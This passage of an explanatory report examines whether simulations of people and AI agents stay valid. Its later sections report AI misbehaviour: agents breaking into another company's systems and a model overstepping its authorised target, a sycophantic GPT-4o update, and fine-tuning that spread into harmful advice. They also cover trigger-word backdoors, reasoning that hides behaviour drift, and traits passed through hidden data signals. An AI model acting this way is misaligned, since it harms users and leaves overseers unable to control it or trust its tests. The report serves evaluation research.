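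However, this link does not explain why showing real answers did so much harm. The prompt based on reasoning from values raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, further from the human figure than any other prompt, yet it produced the smallest errors in treatment effects. Li and Ji acknowledge that the link accounts for only part of the error.

Li and Ji's findings are compatible with those of Ashokkumar and colleagues. Li and Ji measured how far simulated effects were from the true values, and a simulation that doubles every effect does badly on that measure even though its effects correlate well with the real ones. They also included many countries and a measure of action, used smaller models than GPT-4, and studied only climate change. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, gave similar results. Larger and newer models may estimate effects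 better, but developers would still need to test them on effects.

The same caution applies to simulated copies of particular people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* recounts a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models. The copies reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people did when they retook it two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, a copy at that level would match 68%. A newer study, reported in Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), found that such copies don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent. Even a perfect survey score would show only that a copy can reproduce a person's current views, not that it can predict how those views would change.

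### The intervention can change who is being simulated

In a randomised experiment, the people in the two groups are alike on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the intervention or from chance. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why simulated people may differ between groups in other ways, even when a developer tries to put exactly the same person in both. A prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" describes millions of people, and the language model fills in the missing details using everything else in the text, including the intervention.

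Lin and colleagues give the example of two health-coaching agents, one that talks about exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. People who have technical conversations about training are more likely to be serious athletes, so the model simulating the user may continue the first conversation as an athlete and the second as someone who rarely exercises. They call this user drift.

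Suppose the two agents are equally good, but athletes give any coach 6 out of 10 and other people give it 8. If the model plays an athlete in 80% of the technical conversations and 20% of the general ones, the average ratings are

technical agent: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4

general agent: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6

The general agent appears 1.2 points better, and running more simulations will only make the developer more confident in this false result.

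Negative controls, which are questions whose answers the intervention cannot affect, can reveal the problem. Examples are a person's race or citizenship. Two versions of a coaching agent can't change a real customer's race, so if the racial mix of simulated customers differs between the two versions, the model is simulating different people. Lin and colleagues measure the gap by adding up the absolute differences in the share of each answer and halving the total. If 60% of simulated users say they are Democrats after one version and 45% after the other, and the rest all say Republican, the gap is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15. Chance alone produces a small gap, so researchers need to compare the measured gap with the one they would expect from random variation.

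Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In one, simulated users answered an opinion poll after reading a leading statement. In the others, they discussed a book or a film with an agent instructed to praise or criticise it. The gaps were substantial for most models. In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift. This fits the idea that drift comes from skill at inferring context, which would mean that better models could make it worse. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, had the largest drift in the opinion poll.

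The remedy is to add details to the description so that the model has less to fill in. After each round, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about themselves, picked one set of answers at random for each user, and added it to the description for both versions of the intervention. Details about religion or closely related to the topic usually reduced the drift, but general facts such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased it. The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled.

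An estimate can stabilize and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues had no human results for these interventions, so they could show that the two simulated groups had become more alike, but not that the estimates had become more accurate. Negative controls can also miss drift. In the coaching example, the simulated users might report the same race in both conversations even though their fitness differed.

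### Training on experiments and correcting with human data

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on past experiments to improve simulations. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. The simulated answers were therefore more realistic, but given Li and Ji's results, treatment effects would still need a separate check.

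Manning and Horton tested simulated people on games that the model had not been fitted to. As Hullman and colleagues describe the approach, the researcher first defines a complete set of games, for example by varying the number of players and the money at stake, and draws some of them at random for people to play. The researcher uses some of these games to find the best prompts and the rest to measure how well the resulting agents predict human choices. Because the test games are a random sample from a known set, the measured accuracy applies to the whole set, with a margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the games. According to Persson and colleagues, agents built on social-science theory and fitted to related human data often predicted play in unfamiliar games better than simple game theory did.

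The accuracy estimate applies only within the set. If the developer varies the price and the number of sellers, the test covers new combinations of the two, but not a new kind of product. A developer should therefore define the set to include the rule changes the platform may later make.

Other researchers accept that the simulated answers are wrong and use human data to correct them. Persson and colleagues at Spotify use earlier experiments to learn how human answers relate to simulated ones, then apply that relation to a new simulation. For example, if human responses have typically risen by 4 points when simulated responses rose by 10, a simulated rise of 20 points gives a forecast human rise of 8. On the Upworthy data, the raw predictions were 39% of the human effect, and a flexible version of this correction closed the gap.

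The forecast depends on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated answer captures everything about the intervention that affects people. If a new page design also loads more slowly and the language model is given only its text, the simulation misses the effect of the delay. The second is that the relation between simulated and human answers stays the same in the new case. The Lucas critique applies here, since the 4-to-10 ratio was estimated under the old conditions. Developers can test both assumptions on past interventions. The assumptions are hardest to justify for new interventions, where simulation would save the most, and Persson and colleagues conclude that these generally still require human results.

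Persson and colleagues also recommend asking the model the same question several times and averaging the answers. Random variation in a single answer weakens its measured relation to human answers, which makes the corrected effect too small. In an artificial test with a lot of random variation and a true effect of 0.30, using one answer per person gave an estimate of about 0.02, while averaging 200 gave about 0.28. They expect 5 to 10 answers to help substantially in ordinary use.

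A safer method, prediction-powered inference, relies on people who have experienced the intervention itself and uses simulated answers only to make the human result more precise. For an average, the estimate is

human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a larger group)

Suppose 500 customers try a new agent and rate it 40 out of 100 on average. A language model predicts an average of 52 for those 500 people and 50 for 50,000 other customer profiles. The model's prediction for the 500 is 12 points too high, but this error cancels if it is the same in both groups. The difference between the two predictions is then some evidence that the 500 customers are 2 points more favourable than customers in general. The correction is multiplied by a weight, λ. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 40 − (52 − 50) = 38. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as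 precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will stay close to the human average of 40.

Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far brought modest gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, an improvement of about 13%. Work on two large social surveys found improvements of up to 14%. People's answers are hard to predict, partly because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers decide how to split a budget between human and simulated answers.

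### Simulated customers in conversation

Most of these experiments record a reaction to a fixed message. But customers have conversations with AI agents, and an agent's success depends partly on what the customer says. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent passes if it makes the right changes to the company's records.

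*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of how closely it resembled real users, compared with 92.7 for people. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

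Seshadri and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a gap of several points between their results may come entirely from the simulators. Tests with simulated customers also overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. They matched real results less closely for speakers of some dialects, including African American English.

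One study found inflated success overall, while the other found errors in both directions. Both findings can be right because the overall error depends on the mix of tasks, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| | Success with people | Success with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tasks | 60% | 75% |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 20% |
| All tasks, if 70% are moderate | 51% | 58.5% |
| All tasks, if 30% are moderate | 39% | 36.5% |

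The simulation overestimates the agent's performance by 7.5 points when most tasks are moderate and underestimates it by 2.5 points when most are hard. The studies also used different people and different simulators, which could explain some of the disagreement. A cooperative simulated customer helps the agent by giving every detail at once. On a hard task, a real customer may help more by noticing that the agent is confused and explaining the problem differently, though neither study isolates this cause.

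A single correction to the overall success rate would therefore fail when the mix of tasks changed. Developers can report results separately by task difficulty and customer group, and check each result against a small number of real conversations. They should also compare two agents using several simulators. If the better agent changes with the simulator, the result depends on the simulated customers. Training an agent against one simulator may make it good at serving only that simulator's customers.

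### Past shocks and slow learning

Testing a simulation on a dramatic past event provides little evidence that it can predict reactions to something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a developer puts simulated shoppers in the conditions of March 2020 to see whether they hoard toilet paper. They probably will, because the training data contain many accounts of people doing so. Hiding names and dates may not help, as in a backtest on old headlines. The result would show that the model can reproduce a known reaction, but it would be little evidence that the model could have predicted the hoarding in 2019.

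Researchers can avoid this problem by using events from after the training data end or, as Hullman and colleagues point out, by choosing models whose training data are public. But companies usually disclose only the end date of the training data for the large commercial models that have imitated people best.

Using a newer event doesn't test whether simulated people change over time as real people do. Most of the tests above record an answer to a survey question or the outcome of one conversation. Real customers use an agent for months, learn which requests it gets wrong, and change how closely they check its work. A simulated customer on τ-bench starts every task with no memory of the last one. It can imitate someone who has lost trust in the agent if the prompt describes how that happened, but then the developer has supplied the change the simulation was supposed to predict.

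A direct test would follow real and simulated customers through the same sequence of good and bad experiences for several months and compare how much each group changed between the first week and the last. It would have to measure what customers do, such as whether they still let the agent pay without asking them, because Li and Ji found the largest errors in actions. Corrections based on first-week reactions would also need testing, because the relation between simulated and human answers could shift as people gain experience, even if the agent stayed the same.

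## How do people change their behaviour once an AI system is in use?

Researchers have measured how real people change their behaviour once they use an AI system, mostly over periods of half an hour to a year. Some of these changes make the system perform better than a test with users whose behaviour stays fixed would suggest, and others make it perform worse.

### Learning to write better instructions

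People who use a generative model discover what it can do and adjust their prompts to suit it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this adjustment matters when the model improves. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, but none knew which they had.

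Afterwards the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 to see how much the better model would help if people didn't change how they wrote. This raised the average similarity to the target by 0.0084, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The prompts that DALL-E 3's own users had written added another 0.0079, so about half of the total gain came from the model and half from the users. DALL-E 3's users had learned to exploit something that only the new model offered. Their prompts were 24% longer and gave no reliable benefit on DALL-E 2.

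A simulation whose users kept their old prompts would have predicted only half of the real gain from the new model, and the error would appear within the first half hour of use. The even split between the model and its users is a rough estimate, because the p-value for the users' share (0.024) implies a 95% range of about 0.001 to 0.015, and the whole gain was only 0.19 standard deviations. Each participant used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly someone with a year of DALL-E 2 habits would adjust.

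A developer might try to close this gap by having a language model rewrite the old prompts. Jahani and colleagues tested this with a third group of participants, whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them. The rewriting removed 58% of the new model's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. Unlike the participants, GPT-4 was not trying to match a particular picture and did not see the results of earlier attempts. A rewriter given the picture and those results might do better.

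### Liking songs to train the recommender

A user who knows that a recommendation system learns from her clicks has a reason to click differently, which undermines developers' usual assumption that a click reflects her opinion of the item. Suppose she would get 1 point of enjoyment from a cat video, but believes that watching it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.3 points each, instead of a mixture worth 0.5 each. Watching gives her 1 + (10 × 0.3) = 4 points and skipping gives her 10 × 0.5 = 5, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. If she expected only three more recommendations, she would watch it, because watching would give her 1.9 points and skipping would give her 1.5.

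In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for such behaviour with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The player always chose songs at random, and only the instructions varied. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the researchers were studying the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, some read that it would pay more attention to listening time, and the rest were told neither.

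Participants who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. Expecting recommendations also increased the number of ratings by 3.6 and the number of songs skipped within five seconds by 3.0.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But those who read about listening time gave three fewer ratings than those who read nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. If people changed their ratings strategically, to get better recommendations, the information should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. The experiment is good evidence that people's clicks depend on their beliefs about the algorithm, but weaker evidence about their reasons.

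Some participants gave their reasons in a survey afterwards. One disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands, and others used private browsing to keep a search out of their recommendations. About 47% described deliberately influencing the algorithms they use in daily life. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 points across sessions.

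A simulation in which users like a fixed share of each kind of song could be wrong in either direction. If a new algorithm makes poor recommendations and people click more to correct it, a developer who fits simulated users to those clicks will overstate how much people enjoy the music. If people deliberately rate more songs to teach a new system their tastes, the system will learn faster and perform better than the simulation predicts. Both errors are examples of the Lucas critique, because people's behaviour changes with the algorithm. Participants in the experiment changed their behaviour within one session because they had read how the algorithm worked. On a real platform, people would have to work that out from experience, and the experiment doesn't measure how long that takes.

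A customer whose shopping agent learns from her choices might reject an expensive hotel she likes so that the agent doesn't infer she will always pay that much.

### Losing skill when the assistant does the looking

An assistant that is usually right gives people less reason to check for themselves. Suppose a doctor finds 70% of growths on her own and a detection program independently finds 80%. Together they find 94%. If she comes to rely on the program and her own rate falls to 50%, they still find 90% together, so the loss is easy to miss. Without the program, she now finds 50% instead of 70%.

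Evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI program that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards they switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a decline of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

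The AI system may not have caused this decline, because other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking during each examination. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause and treats the result as an early signal.

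With the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also less than before it was introduced. Either they had become less attentive even with its help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the doctors had changed, a randomised trial could mislead, because the change would also affect its control group. A trial in the later months would have shown a gain of 2.9 points with the program (25.3% against 22.4% without it), although detection with it was 3.1 points lower than before anyone used it.

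A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a different program, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
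|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while they had the program. Their detection rate after it was removed was higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, some of whom did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the program's removal were 0.93 times the odds at the start (95% range 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is possible. The adjusted Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Because these ranges overlap, the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

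If doctors' skill declines, a simulation with a doctor whose skill never changes will overstate how well the clinic copes when the program fails and, to a smaller extent, how well it works on an ordinary day. The Polish result suggests that skill could decline within three months. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss, although the experienced ones did their last-phase examinations almost a year after joining the trial, on average. A developer can't derive a correction from such evidence, but can rerun the simulation with a less skilled human backup and check whether the system is still acceptable.

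### Taking more risk behind better brakes

People may also use a safety improvement to get something else they want, such as a faster journey. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety rules for cars by taking more risks, a response researchers call risk compensation. A review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, covers his account and the theory of risk homeostasis. According to that theory, drivers aim for a certain level of risk, so a safer car has no lasting effect unless it changes the level they accept.

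Suppose new brakes would reduce crashes by 15% if nobody drove differently. If drivers then follow other cars more closely, and this raises crashes by 10%, the overall reduction is only 6.5% (0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935). Closer following would have to raise crashes by about 18% to cancel the benefit.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the homeostasis theory on anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so the driver can still steer while braking hard. The brakes had shown clear advantages on test tracks, and an analysis of past crashes had predicted that fitting them to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. The two groups had the same overall crash rate but different types of crashes.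 In a second phase, in 1985 and 1986, the researchers studied how the drivers drove and what they thought, and identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Polish before-and-after comparison. But finding no difference in crashes does not prove that drivers cancelled the whole benefit, because a partial benefit is hard to detect. Each group would need roughly 760 crashes to distinguish a 10% reduction from chance.

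Later studies don't support complete compensation as a general rule. The American road-safety regulator NHTSA lent instrumented cars to drivers for two months, with anti-lock brakes for one month and without them for the other. It found no significant change in speed, following distance, steering or overtaking. The test used only six cars, and a month may be too short for drivers to learn what the brakes can do. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) summarises earlier research as showing that changes in behaviour may partly or completely offset safety measures.

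A safety feature can also fail to help drivers even when they don't take more risks. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, reported more accidents among women and older men whose cars had anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. One possible explanation is that younger men are physically better able to use the brakes. If a safety feature achieves less than the simulation predicted, developers should check whether people can use it before blaming recklessness.

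If people compensate for a safety feature, a simulation with drivers who never change will overstate its benefit. The evidence doesn't show how quickly people compensate, because drivers in the one-month test showed no change and the Munich researchers studied behaviour years after the trial began. People have more opportunity to compensate when they notice the protection in everyday use. For example, a customer who sees that a shopping agent has blocked ten fraudulent sellers may stop checking sellers herself.

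### Months of work with coding agents

Anthropic examined records from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the gradual increase suggests that users steadily come to trust the agent more. It adds that some users may only be adjusting the default settings to their taste.

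*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Suppose an agent starts something harmful in 1% of sessions. Users who approve each action by hand stop half of these harmful actions, while users who approve automatically stop a tenth by interrupting. If 20% of sessions run on automatic approval, harm occurs in 0.58% of all sessions. If 60% do, harm occurs in 0.74%. But if experienced users learn to interrupt in time and stop 40% of harmful actions in those automatic sessions, the 0.74% falls to 0.56%. A simulated user who approves everything by hand could therefore make the agent look safer or less safe than it is, and knowing the share of automatic approvals isn't enough to tell which.

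People also give agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, in the first half of 2026. A growing share of users delegated tasks that would take an experienced person more than a full day. Harder tasks can lower the success rate even if the agent stays the same. For example, if an agent succeeds at 90% of short tasks and 60% of day-long ones, its overall rate falls from 87% to 78% when day-long tasks grow from 10% to 40% of the total. A simulation that kept the original mix of tasks would overstate the success rate, though users may still gain from having more of their work done.

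These records can't separate the effect of experience from other changes over the same months. The products improved, and people who had bad results may have stopped using them, which could leave a group of experienced users who trust the agent more than a typical newcomer ever would. *Evolving with AI* (2026) surveyed developers who used AI coding tools and found that 61.3% reported relying on them more than at first, while 14.5% reported relying on them less. A simulation in which every user gradually comes to trust the agent would leave out users whose reliance falls.

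## Does a test result still hold after the agents are updated?

A developer can change an agent overnight, while users may take months to change how they work with it. The developer may replace the underlying model, fine-tune it (train it further on extra examples), rewrite the agent's instructions, alter its memory, or add tools. Any of these can change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone.

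### A new model, sometimes under an old name

A new underlying model replaces all the weights at once, so no earlier test result carries over automatically. The new model may behave better. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A simulation run with Sol could therefore greatly overstate how often Astra would overstep. But OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and a zero on one test doesn't rule out overstepping elsewhere.

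Companies also change models without renaming them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They first asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

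The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which fine-tuning can easily cause, but saw no evidence that it had lost any capability.

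Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the full set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the results for the primes stayed the same, GPT-4 classified about 70% of the composites correctly in March, so it can't have been answering "prime" every time. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five random composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

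A change in behaviour can break a system even if capability stays the same. In June, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also added ordinary text to the code it wrote. A person can ignore the extra text, but a program that tries to run the whole answer will fail, and another agent that expects a fixed format may fail too.

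In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found an even larger change under a single model name. They used 14 conversations of 20 turns, in which a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio had reversed. The sample is small, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same dates, which suggests the test itself had not changed much. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights, the instructions or something else.

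### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

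| Check before release | What it found or missed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | These focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

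The trial with real users should have been the most realistic check, but its result supported releasing the update. Flattered users may give good ratings, and the training had already rewarded good ratings. A simulation that scores agents by how satisfied simulated users are would have the same weakness. The experts' unease was the only warning. OpenAI overrode it because of the favourable user trial, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

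### Fine-tuning that spreads

The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so training that changes one kind of answer can change others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

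Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching, so the researchers suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from the code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) investigates the mechanism by ranking attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, according to their link to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

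Later studies reproduced the effect but found it less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight main questions because they gave interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. They compared training on insecure code with training on secure code, which leaves out any harm from ordinary fine-tuning. They cite another study in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

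Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the effect. In 5 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 7 cases, it avoided misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted this would work, based on one model with 32 billion weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that both misalignment and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Much of the apparent recovery after retraining on good examples disappeared once they controlled for response length. Developers therefore can't yet predict which fine-tuned models will change broadly, so they have to test each one.

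Such tests can miss the change. Betley and colleagues found that their models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format them as Python code, which resembled the training data. They also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that reasoning before answering can hide a change in a model's behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, harmful behaviour increased steadily with the share of harmful advice. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore see harmful behaviour that did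 not appear in the test. Kaplan tested only one reasoning model, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Instructions, memory and tools

An agent's standing instructions apply to every conversation, so a sentence added for one purpose can affect unrelated conversations too. OpenAI used this broad effect to limit the damage from the GPT-4o update, changing the model's instructions before it could restore the old weights.

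ChatGPT can also contain instructions and filters missing from the interface researchers usually use to test its models. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through that interface as in ChatGPT. The model also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. The difference in harmful behaviour was smaller for ChatGPT-5 and in the opposite direction, with more in ChatGPT. A correction based on one model would therefore have made the estimate for the other less accurate.

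Memory can change how an agent behaves even if its developer doesn't update it. A shopping agent that remembers one complaint about a late parcel may start to favour fast sellers for every purchase. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If a simulation starts every agent with an empty memory, it tests the population only as it would be on the first day of deployment.

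The software around a model, or harness, controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

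| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort settings. At matched settings, the gap was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Comparisons between models can also be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that Sol also did much better with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations.

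These games reward an agent for remembering a long sequence of discoveries, so better memory would probably matter less in a short purchase, but it could matter a great deal in a market that runs for months. Simulated sellers may fail to keep prices high together only because they forget what their rivals charged last week, and a new harness could help them remember.

A new tool can also have uses that its developer did not plan. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. A developer who adds a code tool so a shopping agent can compare prices may also enable it to write and send thousands of messages to sellers.

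### Twenty agents at once

Suppose a platform has tested a population of 20 agents from different companies, and each has a 5% chance per month of a change large enough to matter. If the changes are independent, the probability that all 20 are still the same after a month is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

After three months it is about 5%. An agent that always runs on the latest version of its model could change more often than this. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, though not every update will affect the behaviour a given simulation tested.

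Agents that share a model don't change independently. If the 20 agents run on four models, with five agents on each, and change only when their model does, the probability that the tested population stays unchanged for the month is 0.95⁴, or 81%. The expected number of changed agents is still one per month. But agents now change five at a time, which is more likely to disturb a market than one agent changing.

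Updating one agent can also invalidate test results for agents that were not updated. In a group of 20, if one seller's agent begins to answer in a new format, any of the other 19 may misread its offers. Testing every mix of old and new versions in advance is impractical, because 20 agents with two versions each can be combined in more than a million ways.

Training can pass a fault from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned another model on the rest. This could still make the second model misaligned. A company that trains its agent on another agent's output might therefore give it a fault that the company can't find by reading the data.

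### Multiplying the simulated failure rate

One way to allow for such changes is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, as Reid and colleagues propose, but they give no formula for choosing the factor. The factor needed has varied widely in past changes. GPT-4's error rate on the prime and composite numbers rose from 16.0% to 48.9%, so a factor of about 3 would have covered the increase. Kaplan cites a study in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.07% of the time before fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.68% afterwards, which would have required a factor of almost 10. No factor would have been large enough for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose rate rose from 0% to 20%.

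If a simulation produces no failures, a developer can multiply an upper limit on the failure rate instead of zero. For example, if 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true rate in the simulation is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and a factor of 5 gives a planning rate of 5%. This allows for rare failures that did not occur in the 300 runs, but failures that only an updated agent can produce may have any rate. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for unlikely failures by deliberately disturbing the system, such as by inserting a faulty agent, instead of repeating ordinary runs.

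Developers could base the factor on the largest increase in failures from one version to the next when they run the simulation with several past versions of their agent. This would be better than guessing for routine updates, but it would be of little use for the first version with a new kind of tool.

### Which changes should require a new test?

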